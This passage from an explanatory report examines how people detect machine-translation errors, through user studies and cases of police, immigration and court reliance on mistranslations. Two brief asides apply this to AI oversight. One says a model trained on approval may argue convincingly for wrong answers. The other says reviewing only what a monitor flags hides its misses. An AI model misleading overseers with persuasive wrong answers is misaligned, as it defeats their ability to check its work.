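At the end, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 among those who had seen adequacy errors that didn't matter, 2.90 among those misled by adequacy errors, and 2.81 among those who had seen fluency errors. The first average was significantly higher than the other two, which didn't differ significantly. This qualifies the 2018 result, because adequacy errors do reduce trust when people find out that the errors have hurt them, though only by a tenth of a point here.

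Visitors who had lost points to misleading errors had learned to be more careful, and were also more likely to say they had compared the Spanish and English texts. There was no sign that comparing them helped people who didn't know Spanish well, who still had no way to find the errors.

People rarely get this feedback outside an experiment. If a child gets worse because a translation left out an instruction, the parent may blame the illness and keep trusting the translator. The researchers suggest using similar games to teach people about the limits of machine translation, since players can see the consequences of an error without anyone getting hurt.

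In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested whether people get better at predicting errors with practice. They define a *mental model* as a person's understanding of where a system works and where it fails. They recruited 45 people with varying knowledge of French and gave them 16 short passages of French speech, which Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition and translation system, had translated into English.

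Each passage came with a multiple-choice question, which a separate AI model would answer from the English text. The participants' job was to decide which sentences, if any, to send to a professional for retranslation. The researchers had chosen 11 passages in which a translation error led the model to the wrong answer and 5 that Whisper had translated correctly. If the model answered correctly, the participant scored

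12 × (1 − sentences retranslated / sentences in the passage)

and if an uncorrected error led to a wrong answer, they lost 6 points. By these rules, someone who never asked for a retranslation would finish with 5 × 12 − 11 × 6 = −6 points, and someone who always retranslated everything would finish with 0. To do well, participants had to find the sentence that mattered and leave the others alone.

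| Knowledge of French | People | Change in accuracy per question (percentage points) | Change in score per question | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 13 | +0.9 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Intermediate | 18 | +1.8 | +0.2 | 40.5 |
| Fluent | 14 | +1.6 | +0.2 | 57.0 |

Intermediate and fluent speakers learned to choose better. The basic group's accuracy also rose, but its scores didn't, because its members asked for more and more retranslations to avoid the penalty. The retranslations made them more accurate, but they didn't get better at predicting errors. Even this group included people who knew some French, and someone who knew none would probably find the task at least as hard.

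Intermediate speakers may have improved fastest because fluent speakers were already good at the start. With so few people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

Participants improved most at catching translations that sounded unnatural or incomplete, or where Whisper had probably confused similar-sounding words. They had more trouble learning that Whisper did worse on sport than on science. When asked afterwards how they spotted errors, they most often mentioned unnatural, word-for-word translation. Practice therefore mainly made them better at using fluency to judge translations, which doesn't help them catch errors that read well.

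### Why highlighted errors raised accuracy and over-reliance

Han and colleagues also gave some participants extra help. One group saw a transcript of the French speech, and another saw the English translation with suspected errors highlighted by software.

| Help | Questions answered correctly | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

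The highlights led to the highest accuracy but the lowest score, because people often sent any highlighted sentence for retranslation. For example, if the software highlights three of a passage's four sentences, retranslating all three will probably fix the error that matters, but it earns only 3 points, compared with 9 for retranslating the right sentence alone. People over-relied on the highlights, accepting warnings about harmless sentences without judging those sentences for themselves.

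In this experiment, a false alarm did no harm beyond lost points, since a professional retranslation never made a passage worse. Over-reliance would be more dangerous if users treated every unhighlighted sentence as safe, because they would accept any error the software missed.

The highlighting software could also compare Whisper's output with a correct English version, which a monolingual user's software would not have, so real highlights would probably be less accurate. The drop in score is tentative because each condition had only 15 people. Among fluent French speakers, the average was 71.0 without help and 43.0 with highlights, but that comparison involves just nine people.

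### When every translation is fluent

Fluency is useful as a *proxy* for adequacy, a visible quality that stands in for one the reader can't see, only if wrong translations tend to read worse than right ones. Bayes' rule shows how much a reader learns from seeing that a translation is fluent:

odds(wrong | fluent) = odds(wrong) × P(fluent | wrong) / P(fluent | right)

Suppose a weak system gets 40% of sentences wrong. If 30% of its wrong sentences and 90% of its right ones are fluent, a fluent sentence has about an 18% chance of being wrong. A reader who rejects clumsy sentences avoids most of the errors. A stronger system might get only 5% wrong, with 97% of its wrong sentences and 99% of its right ones fluent. A fluent sentence then has a 4.9% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for all sentences. Users of the stronger system are much safer overall, but fluency barely helps them find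 the remaining errors.

Not all translation systems have reached that point. The Somali hospital instructions read badly enough to arouse suspicion, and clumsy wording was still a useful clue to Whisper's errors. Fluency stops being a reliable sign of accuracy first in the languages and subjects where systems are best, and people who have learned to trust fluent output may not notice.

Showing readers the source doesn't necessarily solve this, even when they can read it. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 306 people English texts prepared in advance, but told them that a system had produced the texts by translating English originals into Chinese and back. Some participants saw versions written to be easy to read, and others saw versions revised to stay closer to the original. Everyone could compare their version with the English source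 on the same screen.

For simple stories, people rated the more faithful versions 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the difference was only 0.02, although the easy versions had lost much more of the original. Participants gave a single rating for overall quality, so some may have noticed the losses but preferred the easier text. The researchers also tested the two kinds of version in separate periods. Still, the result suggests that people need to understand a source well, not just have it in front of them, before their ratings reflect what a translation leaves out.

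People who oversee AI models face the same problem when they judge answers by how convincing they are. This works reasonably well when wrong answers tend to contain contradictions or obvious gaps in reasoning. It works less well once a model can produce fluent arguments for both right and wrong answers, which it may learn to do if trained on people's approval. Showing overseers more of the underlying evidence helps only if they can interpret it.

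The source text offers some better clues. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two works by Galen, an ancient Greek physician. Specialists gave the translations of a theoretical work an average of 95.2 out of 100. Translations of a book of drug recipes averaged only 79.9, mainly because the models failed badly on two passages full of rare terms. The models did nearly as well on the other passages as on the theoretical work, so someone who had seen only those passages would have had little reason to expect the failures.

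Passages with rarer terms scored lower, with a correlation of −0.97, though the two disastrous passages probably account for much of this correlation. Software can count rare terms and warn a reader who knows no Greek. Automatic quality scores were less useful. They agreed moderately with the specialists when translations varied widely in quality, but none could distinguish between the better ones.

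## Mistranslations that police, immigration officials and courts relied on

When police officers, immigration officials or judges rely on a misleading translation, somebody else can lose their freedom or an asylum claim, and the official may never learn of the mistake. The museum visitors who trusted a misleading translation lost a few points and found out straight away that they had been wrong. Journalists and courts have documented a handful of cases involving officials, with evidence ranging from court rulings to one translator's recollection.

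### The "good morning" arrest

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself smiling beside a bulldozer at a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. The Arabic caption was a greeting, roughly "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation rendered it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement.

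This was an inbound translation for officers who read only Hebrew, and any colleague who read Arabic could have checked it. According to the newspaper Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that the bulldozer added to the officers' suspicion because attackers had used such vehicles before. The officers discovered the mistake only while interrogating the man. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* reports that they released him after several hours and that Facebook apologised.

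A police spokeswoman confirmed to Magid that officers had arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and released him when the suspicion proved false. But police would neither confirm nor deny the details in Haaretz, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). The claim that nobody who read Arabic had seen the post therefore rests on Haaretz's reporting.

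Facebook didn't explain the error publicly. Commenters on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) who knew Arabic read the word in the screenshot as something like "may He make them spend the morning", short for a colloquial blessing. One found a rare dictionary sense of the same verb, "to attack in the morning". Others thought the system had confused it with a similar-looking verb meaning "to slaughter" or "to hurt". The Hebrew and English versions roughly agreed, but both came from the same company's system, so their agreement would have given an officer who compared them little reason to believe either.

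### Asylum claims that seemed to contradict themselves

In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the migrant-aid coalition Respond Crisis Translation, was working with a Pashto-speaking Afghan refugee. A US court had already refused the refugee asylum. The refugee had said in interviews that she went through a certain event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. Mirkhail went over the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we", according to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023).

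The translation of the asylum applicant's statement used "we" in place of "I". Both read naturally in English, so the statement alone gave no sign of the error. The judge noticed that it contradicted the interviews, but doubted the applicant instead of the translation. Asylum judges often treat inconsistency as a sign that a story is untrue, so a changed pronoun can seriously damage an applicant's case.

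The evidence for this case is thin. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an unnamed translator told what appears to be the same story, but called it recent and said the language was Dari. Neither report names the translation tool or cites a court decision, so readers can't tell whether the judge had other reasons for the refusal.

The Star's *AI’s ‘insane’ translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* describes a Brazilian man, given the pseudonym Carlos, who spent six months in immigration detention. He spoke Portuguese and couldn't read. To complete the asylum papers, he spoke into a tablet, and an app translated his words into English. The form that reached the court had the wrong names for his city and state, and some of its sentences were reversed.

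Carlos could not have checked the form in any language. An English-speaking official could have caught the wrong place names with a map of Brazil and a few questions, but would have needed an interpreter to ask them. Samara Zuza, another translator from Respond Crisis Translation, found the errors when she began working with Carlos, and the authorities released him in May 2020. Zuza thinks the court rejected earlier attempts to secure his release because of the errors. This is plausible, but the article doesn't give the court's reasons.

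### Vetting refugees with Google Translate

In both asylum cases a translator eventually read the papers, but this was much less likely under the American system for checking refugees' social media. In 2019, ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can't Replace Human Translators* revealed an internal manual from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that vets refugees, which a refugee advocacy group had obtained through a public records request. In it, the agency recommended free online translation as the most efficient way to read foreign-language posts and gave officers step-by-step instructions for using Google Translate.

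The manual covered refugees joining a spouse or parent who already had refugee status. The United States admitted 1,679 such refugees in 2017. USCIS carried out 11,740 social media screenings of all kinds in the 2018 fiscal year. The agency didn't answer when ProPublica asked whether officers used the same procedure for other refugees.

Officers could ask for an expert translation. The agency conceded in the manual that online tools might "occasionally" be inadequate for dialect or colloquial language, but left each officer to decide when they were inadequate. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, pointed out that officers who don't know the language are unlikely to know when a post needs another look.

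USCIS already had reason to doubt automatic translation. The draft review of one of its social media vetting trials concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient". Another review, from June 2016, found that two cases with potentially damaging posts needed a native Arabic speaker who knew the region.

ProPublica asked language professors to compare Google's translations of casual tweets with their own. One professor read an Urdu sentence as a remark about getting many spankings from one's parents but also plenty of love. Google's version was "The beating is too big and the love is too windy." An officer would probably suspect an error there. The error was harder to catch in a Persian joke about officials whose relatives live in the West. The original asked "Whose child lives in America?" Google's version, "When will you taste America?", is odd, but someone looking for threats might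 read it as one.

The examples came from a small, informal test, and the technology has changed a lot since 2019. The more lasting problem is that nobody was likely to discover an error. ProPublica didn't identify anyone whom USCIS had refused because of a mistranslated post, and the agency has said it wouldn't refuse a refugee on the basis of social media alone. But refugee advocates say that people it does refuse usually get little detail about the reason. They can request a review, but they can't point out that a translation was wrong if they don't know that an officer relied on it.

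### A ChatGPT translation in a British tribunal

The most recent of these cases, *AA v SOSHD*, came to light because of a sentence unrelated to the meaning of the original. It was an appeal against the British government's refusal of a protection claim, and the immigration chamber of the First-tier Tribunal decided it on 5 October 2026. The barrister Lee (2026) quotes the relevant passages.

A witness known as YR provided a letter in English. According to YR, he and the appellant had taken part in political activities together in Egypt, and the appellant was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. At the hearing, YR first said that he had written the letter with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it. But the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format" or "more neutral wording". Judge CJ Williams recognised this as a typical chatbot follow-up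 and asked about it. YR then said that he had written the letter himself in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

The judge discovered only that a machine was involved, and wouldn't have done so if someone had deleted the last sentence. Nobody identified a mistranslation. The appellant's own solicitors had filed the letter, and Williams called it unfortunate that the tribunal had to notice this. The solicitors could have asked YR how he produced the English, or had a professional translate the Arabic.

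The Home Office's representative objected that YR claimed more about the appellant's political role than the appellant did. He did not argue that the letter deserved less weight because ChatGPT was used to translate it, since a person had also been involved. Because nobody disputed the translation, the case offers little guidance on how much weight a tribunal should give to a machine-translated letter.

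Even so, the representative's objection could depend on the translation. If the Arabic had called the appellant "well known" and ChatGPT had translated this as "distinguished", the letter would have exaggerated the appellant's role without YR intending it. There is no sign that this happened. The daughter's comparison would be the main protection against such an error, and it was a real check because she apparently read both languages. But the tribunal knew of the comparison from YR, who had earlier given a different account of how the letter was made.

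### Asking permission to search a car

American judges have examined machine translation most closely in cases where police used it to ask for permission to search a car. These translations are outbound, so the officer can't read the version the driver receives.

In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a case in the US District Court for the District of Kansas, a state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a driver, "Can I search the car?" The Spanish was "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" The driver agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine, according to an interpreter's blog post, *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026). The court threw out the evidence. It accepted that an officer might use the tool to learn a driver's name or destination, but not to obtain consent to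 a search. Criminal Legal News reports that live interpreters had been available during the stop.

A Pennsylvania trooper had even clearer warning that the translation was unreliable. During a stop in December 2018, Google Translate left some of the driver's long answers untranslated and turned another into a remark about seeing "a bear for the girl". According to the blog, the trooper had professionally translated consent forms in the car but didn't use them. The state's Superior Court, in an opinion by Dubow (2021), agreed with the lower court that the driver had not validly consented.

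Judges can have trouble with the language too. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent* describes a federal case from Pennsylvania in which the officer's app had used the verb "registrar". The court was not convinced that the app had translated the request accurately, partly because the government offered no evidence that the word means "to search". It is an ordinary Spanish verb for searching a vehicle. Other courts have accepted "buscar", which fits less well. A judge who relies on the evidence the lawyers bring may therefore reject a good translation and accept a poor one. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* reports that the judge in the Pennsylvania case found Google Translate inadequate but still allowed the fentanyl from the search as evidence.

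Police now carry newer versions of these tools. KIRO 7's *Redmond officer uses A.I. bodycam to translate at traffic stop* (August 2026) reported that a body camera with AI translation had helped an officer and a driver have a fairly normal encounter. That is encouraging, but a conversation can go smoothly even when the two people understand it slightly differently.

### When the machine decides what a human will check

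New Zealand police used machine translation to choose which conversations a human translator would see, according to documents that the broadcaster RNZ obtained under the country's freedom of information law (Pennington, 2026, *Police AI*).

The first investigation concerned a killing in 2024. Police had intercepted 250 hours of phone calls in Mandarin, across more than 2,500 files, and feared that some suspects would flee. Whisper, the speech system from the experiment with French passages, processed the recordings in 10 hours. A person would have needed about 750 hours and cost about $50,000. Officers used the results to decide which conversations to focus on, and qualified translators had to validate anything used as evidence.

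Police then tested Whisper for six months under rules that officers repeatedly broke, for example by using it on English recordings. They withdrew it in March 2025, except in a few approved cases, and reintroduced it later that year. Investigators on another case, probably a financial one, put 350,000 lines of Chinese from the messaging service WeChat into Google Translate. They explained in an email that they needed to grade the material and decide what was important enough to send to the translators.

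Pennington's report is mostly about privacy and broken rules, and it includes no mistranslation. The requirement for human validation guards well against cases like the "good morning" arrest. If the machine turns a greeting into a threat, the line goes to a translator, who corrects it. But an officer is likely to leave out a threat that the machine has turned into a greeting, so no translator will see it. Human validation can therefore make the evidence in court accurate without finding important material in the lines that were left out.

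Developers who use one AI model to monitor another face the same problem. If people review only the outputs the monitor flags, they can count its false alarms but not its misses. To find the misses, they also have to review some of the outputs it passed.

### How context made the errors more convincing

In the 2017 arrest, officers had a second piece of evidence, the photo, and it seemed to support the translation. Whether it really did depends on how much more likely such a photo is with a threat than with a greeting:

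odds(threat | translation and photo) = odds(threat | translation) × P(photo | threat) / P(photo | greeting)

A photo of a bulldozer would fit a threat, given the earlier attacks, but it would fit a construction worker's greeting at least as well, since bulldozers are part of the job. The last fraction was therefore probably close to 1 or below it, and the photo should have left the officers about as suspicious as before. They seem to have considered how well it matched a threat but not how well it matched an innocent post.

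The same thing happened in the Afghan case. The interviews contradicted the statement, and either a false story or a translation error would explain that. To suspect a translation error, the judge would have had to know that a machine had produced the English and that it might confuse pronouns.

Searching large numbers of texts for something alarming makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose police use an extremely accurate translator to scan a million harmless posts and ten real threats, and it turns only one harmless post in 100,000 into a threat. Even if it translates every real threat correctly, officers will see twenty apparent threats that could lead to an arrest, and ten of them will be mistranslations of harmless posts.

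### Who bears the cost

The person who relied on the translation was rarely the one with the most to lose from an error:

| Case | Who relied on the translation | Who stood to lose most | How the problem came out | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good morning" post | Israeli police | The man they arrested | Police questioned him | Within hours of the arrest |
| "I" changed to "we" | US court | The asylum applicant | A translator read the papers | After the refusal |
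| Carlos's form | US court | Carlos, in detention | A translator read the form | By the end of six months' detention |
| Refugee vetting | USCIS officers | Refugees and their families | No individual error is known | – |
| *AA v SOSHD* | The tribunal | The appellant | The judge noticed leftover chatbot text | By the hearing |
| *Cruz-Zamora* | Kansas trooper | The driver | The defence challenged the search | Six months after the stop |

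The savings went to the organisations using the tools. Online translation gave USCIS a free alternative to hiring linguists, and New Zealand police avoided hundreds of hours of work. Ariel Koren, founder of Respond Crisis Translation, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that cutting costs was a large incentive for government contractors and aid organisations. The group has an interest in the debate because it supplies human translators and refuses to use machine translation. Its translators also do much of the work of correcting mistranslations.

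Who bears the consequences of an error affects how careful people are. In the experiment with French passages, participants who lost points for an uncorrected error began to ask for more retranslations. An immigration officer who misreads a post faces no penalty and usually hears nothing more about it, so the officer has no way to learn which translations to distrust.

In *Cruz-Zamora*, the prosecution lost evidence because the trooper had relied on Google Translate, which gave other police forces a reason to use interpreters or printed forms. The possibility of such a ruling also gives defence lawyers a reason to have a bilingual person check the recording. An asylum applicant has as much reason to want this check, but may have no lawyer or no money for a translator. Excluding evidence also protects few people, since it does nothing for a driver who had nothing illegal in the car.

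### Why these cases can't give an error rate

It would be useful to know how often officials act on a serious mistranslation. Counting the known cases doesn't help much, because the count depends on several quantities at once:

known cases = translations relied on × share with serious errors × share of those errors found × share of found errors made public

Suppose officials have relied on a million translations, and the public knows of ten serious errors. Those ten could be 1% of 1,000 serious errors, or half of 20. The error rate would be fifty times as high in the first case as in the second, but the ten known errors would look the same in both.

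The known cases are also unrepresentative. When a mistranslation gets an innocent man arrested, he will protest, and questioning him may reveal the mistake, but nobody protests when one makes a real threat look harmless or a weak asylum claim look stronger. Court rulings on car searches come almost entirely from searches that found something, because a driver who misunderstood the question but had an empty boot seldom ends up in court. Errors are also discovered sooner in public posts, which many bilingual people can see, than in asylum files, which have far fewer readers. When the German embassy to Afghanistan posted a garbled tweet in Pashto in 2023, native speakers ridiculed it and the embassy deleted it.

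Two estimates from Respond Crisis Translation look more like rates. One of its translators told Rest of World that he would expect at least 40% of decisions on Afghan asylum applications to be wrong if officials relied on machines. The Star reports that a translator with the group estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. The first figure is a prediction, and the second covers only one translator's cases. Because people turn to the group when they need language help, those cases probably include more than the usual share of bad translations.

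Incident collections have the same limitation. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, reprints Rest of World's article on the Afghan claim. Entries like this can show that a kind of failure happens and how, which is enough to justify looking for more, but a lack of entries doesn't show that a system is safe, especially if nobody able to recognise its errors has been looking.

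To measure the error rate, researchers would need a random sample of the translations officials relied on, including those behind successful claims and posts that officers judged harmless. Bilingual checkers would compare each translation with its source without knowing the outcome of the case. Agencies would therefore have to keep the original text or recording together with the translation the official saw. Martos and colleagues graded hospital instructions in a similar way, and their results differed so much between languages that a single overall rate would not be very useful.

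A moderate sample is enough when errors are fairly common. If checkers found serious errors in 20 of 1,000 translations, the true rate would probably be between about 1% and 3%. Rare errors require much larger samples. When a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For example, if translators checked 3,000 of the WeChat lines that New Zealand investigators had set aside and found nothing important, as many as 1 in 1,000 of the set-aside lines could still be important. If nearly all of the 350,000 lines had been set aside, that could mean as many as 350 important lines.

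Even a reliable estimate of the error rate wouldn't show how many decisions were wrong, because many mistranslations make no difference to the outcome and officials may refuse a claim for several reasons. Researchers could give one group of experienced decision-makers machine translations of a set of files, give another group accurate translations of the same files, and compare how often each group refused the claims. With enough files, the difference would show how many refusals were due to the machine translation, which researchers can't tell from the Afghan refugee's papers or Carlos's alone.

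## Checking tools for people who read only one language

The Kansas trooper who wanted to search a car could have translated the Spanish version of his question back into English before using it. If it had come back as "Can I look for the car?", he would have known something was wrong. But it might have come back as his original question, "Can I search the car?", and he would not have noticed the mistake.

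Software can now check a translation in several other ways, but each can mislead users too. In nearly all the experiments on these tools, users were translating out of their own language, so they could read the original.

### Translating the translation back

*Back-translation* means translating a translated text back into its original language so that the writer can compare the result with the original. Suppose a nurse writes "Take two tablets at eight, unless you have a fever," and the Spanish version leaves out the part about fever. An accurate back-translation reads "Take two tablets at eight," so the nurse can see what is missing.

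Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gave examples of the check missing a bad translation and flagging a good one. Babelfish, an early free translation website, turned "tit for tat" into a meaningless Portuguese phrase and then back into "tit for tat", so the two errors cancelled out. It also turned "Select this link to look at our home page" into acceptable Italian, but the Italian came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page", which would have led a user to throw away a good translation.

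Somers also used five translation systems to translate four texts of about 100 sentences into another language and back, and scored the translations in both directions. On one standard measure, the correlation between the outward and return scores was −0.04, so a good return translation did not indicate a good outward one. On another it was 0.61, which Somers still thought too low to be useful. But both measures count matching words, and the systems of 2005 often fell back on translating word by word, which restores most of the original words whether or not the foreign text makes sense. Somers conceded that human ratings might have given a different result.

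Newer systems seldom translate word by word, but translating the text back can still hide errors. If the nurse writes "Your cousin can collect you," the Spanish must use either "primo" (a male cousin) or "prima" (a female one). If the system picks the wrong one, even a perfect return translation will read "your cousin", because the English word covers both. A capable system may also infer the intended meaning of a garbled phrase and return clean English, so improving the return translation can make some errors harder to see.

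### Scores, highlights and explanations

*Quality estimation* software predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a human reference translation. Developers train it on translations that people have graded or corrected, and it learns to predict the grade from the source text and the translation. It usually produces a number that means little to an ordinary user.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, converted the scores from one such program, COMET-QE, into three labels. They set the boundaries using 125 sentences that a bilingual physician had judged. On a scale from −1 to 1, a score above 0.101 meant that the translation was consistent with the source, a score below 0.072 meant that it missed significant parts, and a score in between meant that it kept "most of the meaning". The boundaries are only 0.029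 apart, so a small error in the score could move a translation from the worst label to the best. In their experiment, the software gave the top label to two of the nine translations that bilingual physicians judged could cause moderate or worse harm.

Error highlights are more specific because they mark the words that may be wrong. But a user who can't read those words learns only where the problem might be. Omissions are harder to highlight because the missing words don't appear in the translation.

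Zouhar and colleagues tried to solve the first problem by highlighting the English words that had led to the suspected errors. With their best Czech translation system, the software behind the highlights classified 77% of words correctly, but its F1 score for the bad words was only 0.14. F1 combines the share of bad words found with the share of warnings that were right, and a perfect score is 1. Most words in a good translation are fine, so software can classify most words correctly and still be nearly useless for finding errors.

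A language model can also read both texts and write a short explanation of what is right or wrong in the translation. This takes the least effort from users, who get an assessment in their own language. But they can't compare the explanation with the Spanish, so they have no direct way to tell whether the errors it reports are real or its praise is deserved.

### Asking both texts the same questions

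Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, built a checking tool around questions and answers. For an English text that a machine has translated into Spanish, it works like this:

1. A language model lists the separate facts in the English source, and another program removes any that contradict it.
2. A language model turns the remaining facts into questions.
3. The model answers the questions from the English source.
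4. Google Translate turns the Spanish back into English, and the model answers the same questions from that version.
5. The user compares the two sets of answers, or software scores how much they overlap.

For the nurse's instruction, the table might look like this:

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should you take? | Two | Two |
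| When should you not take them? | When you have a fever | Not stated |

The second row shows the nurse both the omission and why it matters. But none of the questions covered what time to take the tablets, so the table wouldn't reveal a wrong time in the Spanish, such as nine. AskQE generated about 3.4 questions per passage, and the passages averaged 25 words. It also had trouble with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small".

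The tool depends on back-translation and can inherit its mistakes. Ki and colleagues argue that a good back-translation system is unlikely to hide an error and will at worst add new ones, making the tool too cautious. That is probably right for a wrong number or a missing clause, which should still be visible after back-translation. It isn't right for the error about the cousin's sex, which no English question about that sentence would reveal unless the original mentioned the cousin's sex somewhere.

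AskQE distinguished minor errors from serious ones much better when researchers had planted the errors. The average overlap between answers was 0.815 for translations with planted misspellings and 0.496 for those with a changed meaning. On machine translations of biomedical texts, whose errors professionals had marked, the average fell only from 0.736 for the mildest category to 0.688 for critical errors. Ki and colleagues then simulated a user who accepted or rejected these translations according to a tool's score. Decisions based on AskQE matched the professionals' judgements 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for a score based on back-translation alone and 63.77% for xCOMET, a quality estimation program. The simulation included no actual users, who might interpret a table of answers quite differently from how a formula scores it.

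### Which tools helped people decide

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested four of these tools on 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. They excluded one participant who failed the attention checks, leaving 72. Participants imagined sending official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour, and decided whether each of 20 translations was safe to share or needed a bilingual's review. Each participant had the same tool throughout, and saw its output after each decision before deciding again.

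The researchers started with correct human translations and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to insert errors. Half the translations were unsafe, with errors that were mostly changed words or omissions. The safe ones had either no error or a minor one, such as a misspelling. Five bilingual people voted on which translations were safe.

| Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unsafe translations caught | Safe translations accepted | Right decisions changed to wrong (share of all decisions) |
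|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 75.3% | 10.0% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 80.5% | 7.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 84.8% | 7.8% |

Ki and colleagues report improvements of 9.31% for explanations, 18.7% for back-translation and 16.1% for question tables. Their appendix shows that these are relative gains, equal to about 6, 11 and 11 percentage points, but their overall average gain of 8.32% is in percentage points. The gain from highlights, about 5 points, was not statistically significant.

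People who used question tables had the highest final accuracy, but they had also been the most accurate before using them. Back-translation improved accuracy slightly more, and the final difference between the two groups was not significant. The comparison did not include a group that reconsidered its answers without help, so some of each gain may have come from taking a second look.

People were much worse at judging the unsafe translations. Without help, they caught 50.9% of them, about what a coin toss would catch. Even with question tables, they would have sent the neighbour 31% of the unsafe ones. People caught almost as many with explanations as with question tables. The main weakness of explanations was false alarms, with people who read them rejecting 29% of the safe translations. Explanations might be nearly as good as question tables for a hospital that would much rather pay for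 an unnecessary review than miss an error.

The last column of the table shows what Ki and colleagues call over-reliance, meaning people who were right and then changed their minds. It excludes anyone who wrongly approved a translation and was then reassured by a back-translation that hid the error, because their decision stayed the same. The researchers count such cases as "under-reliance", which ranged from 15.3% of decisions with question tables to 25.6% with highlights. Some of this was misplaced trust in a misleading tool, so the over-reliance figures are probably too low.

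The five bilinguals all agreed on the safe translations and split about four to one on the unsafe ones, so one of them working alone would have scored roughly 90%. Question tables closed about 44% of the gap between unaided monolingual users and that score, back-translation about 38%, and explanations 22%. People rated all three equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, so their ratings were a poor guide to which tool helped them most.

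### Why back-translation doesn't always help

To test back-translation, Zouhar and colleagues showed 52 English speakers web forms containing messages, such as a request to a hotel, and asked them to produce each message in Czech or Estonian. People could rephrase their English until they were satisfied with the result. Back-translation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers saw no significant improvement in the translations. The correlation between people's confidence and translation quality was only 0.14.

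Rephrasing the input sometimes improved the translation. "I teach my son English" came out in Czech as teaching "my son, an Englishman", and changing "English" to "English language" fixed this. But another participant changed "if my ID has expired" to "if my ID is out of date" and got ungrammatical Czech about an ID becoming obsolete. When people whose only aid was back-translation rephrased a message, the translation became more faithful to what they had typed, by 0.33 points on average. But what they typed became less faithful to the message on the form, by 0.24 points. The translations ended up slightly closer to the intended message, but the difference could be due to chance. Zouhar and colleagues suspect that the raters treated harmless rewording as a change of meaning, so the real drift from the form's message may be smaller than the scores suggest.

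Mehandru and colleagues had 65 physicians who knew no Chinese judge Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from emergency department instructions. All of them first decided without help whether they would give each translation to a patient. Then 35 saw back-translations and 30 saw the quality labels. The researchers scored each physician as follows:

score = 100 × average of (± confidence / 5)

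with a plus for a right decision and a minus for a wrong one. Confidence ran from 1 to 5, so a physician who was always right and fully confident would score 100. Quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation barely changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6.

Yet back-translation was much better at revealing the dangerous errors:

| Sentence | Risk from its translation | Rejected with back-translation | Rejected with quality label |
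|---|---|---|---|
| Doses of two antibiotics, Keflex and doxycycline | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee." | High | 91% | 37% |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Advice to drink fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Advice to avoid ibuprofen and similar painkillers | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Physicians with back-translations did worse on the good translations, so part of their success with bad ones may have come from rejecting more translations overall. They also had less confidence in their tool, rating it an average of 1.6 on a five-point scale for clinical use, while the other group rated the quality labels 2.6. A hospital that followed its doctors' preferences would have chosen the quality labels, even though physicians using them missed more of the dangerous errors.

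These studies gave people different tasks. A physician who sees something odd in a back-translation can refuse to hand over the page. Zouhar and colleagues' participants had to fix the problem, and a back-translation doesn't show how to do that in a language the writer can't read. Their translations were also already good, averaging over 4 out of 5, which left little to improve.

The planted errors probably made Ki and colleagues' task easier. Each was a specific change to an otherwise accurate translation, so it stood out when the text was translated back into English. Google Translate did the back-translation but hadn't produced the Spanish. In the other two experiments, the same company's or research group's technology translated in both directions, which makes errors more likely to cancel out. Back-translation therefore seems most useful to people who can reject a translation and who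 check it with a different system from the one that produced it.

### When the user can't read the original

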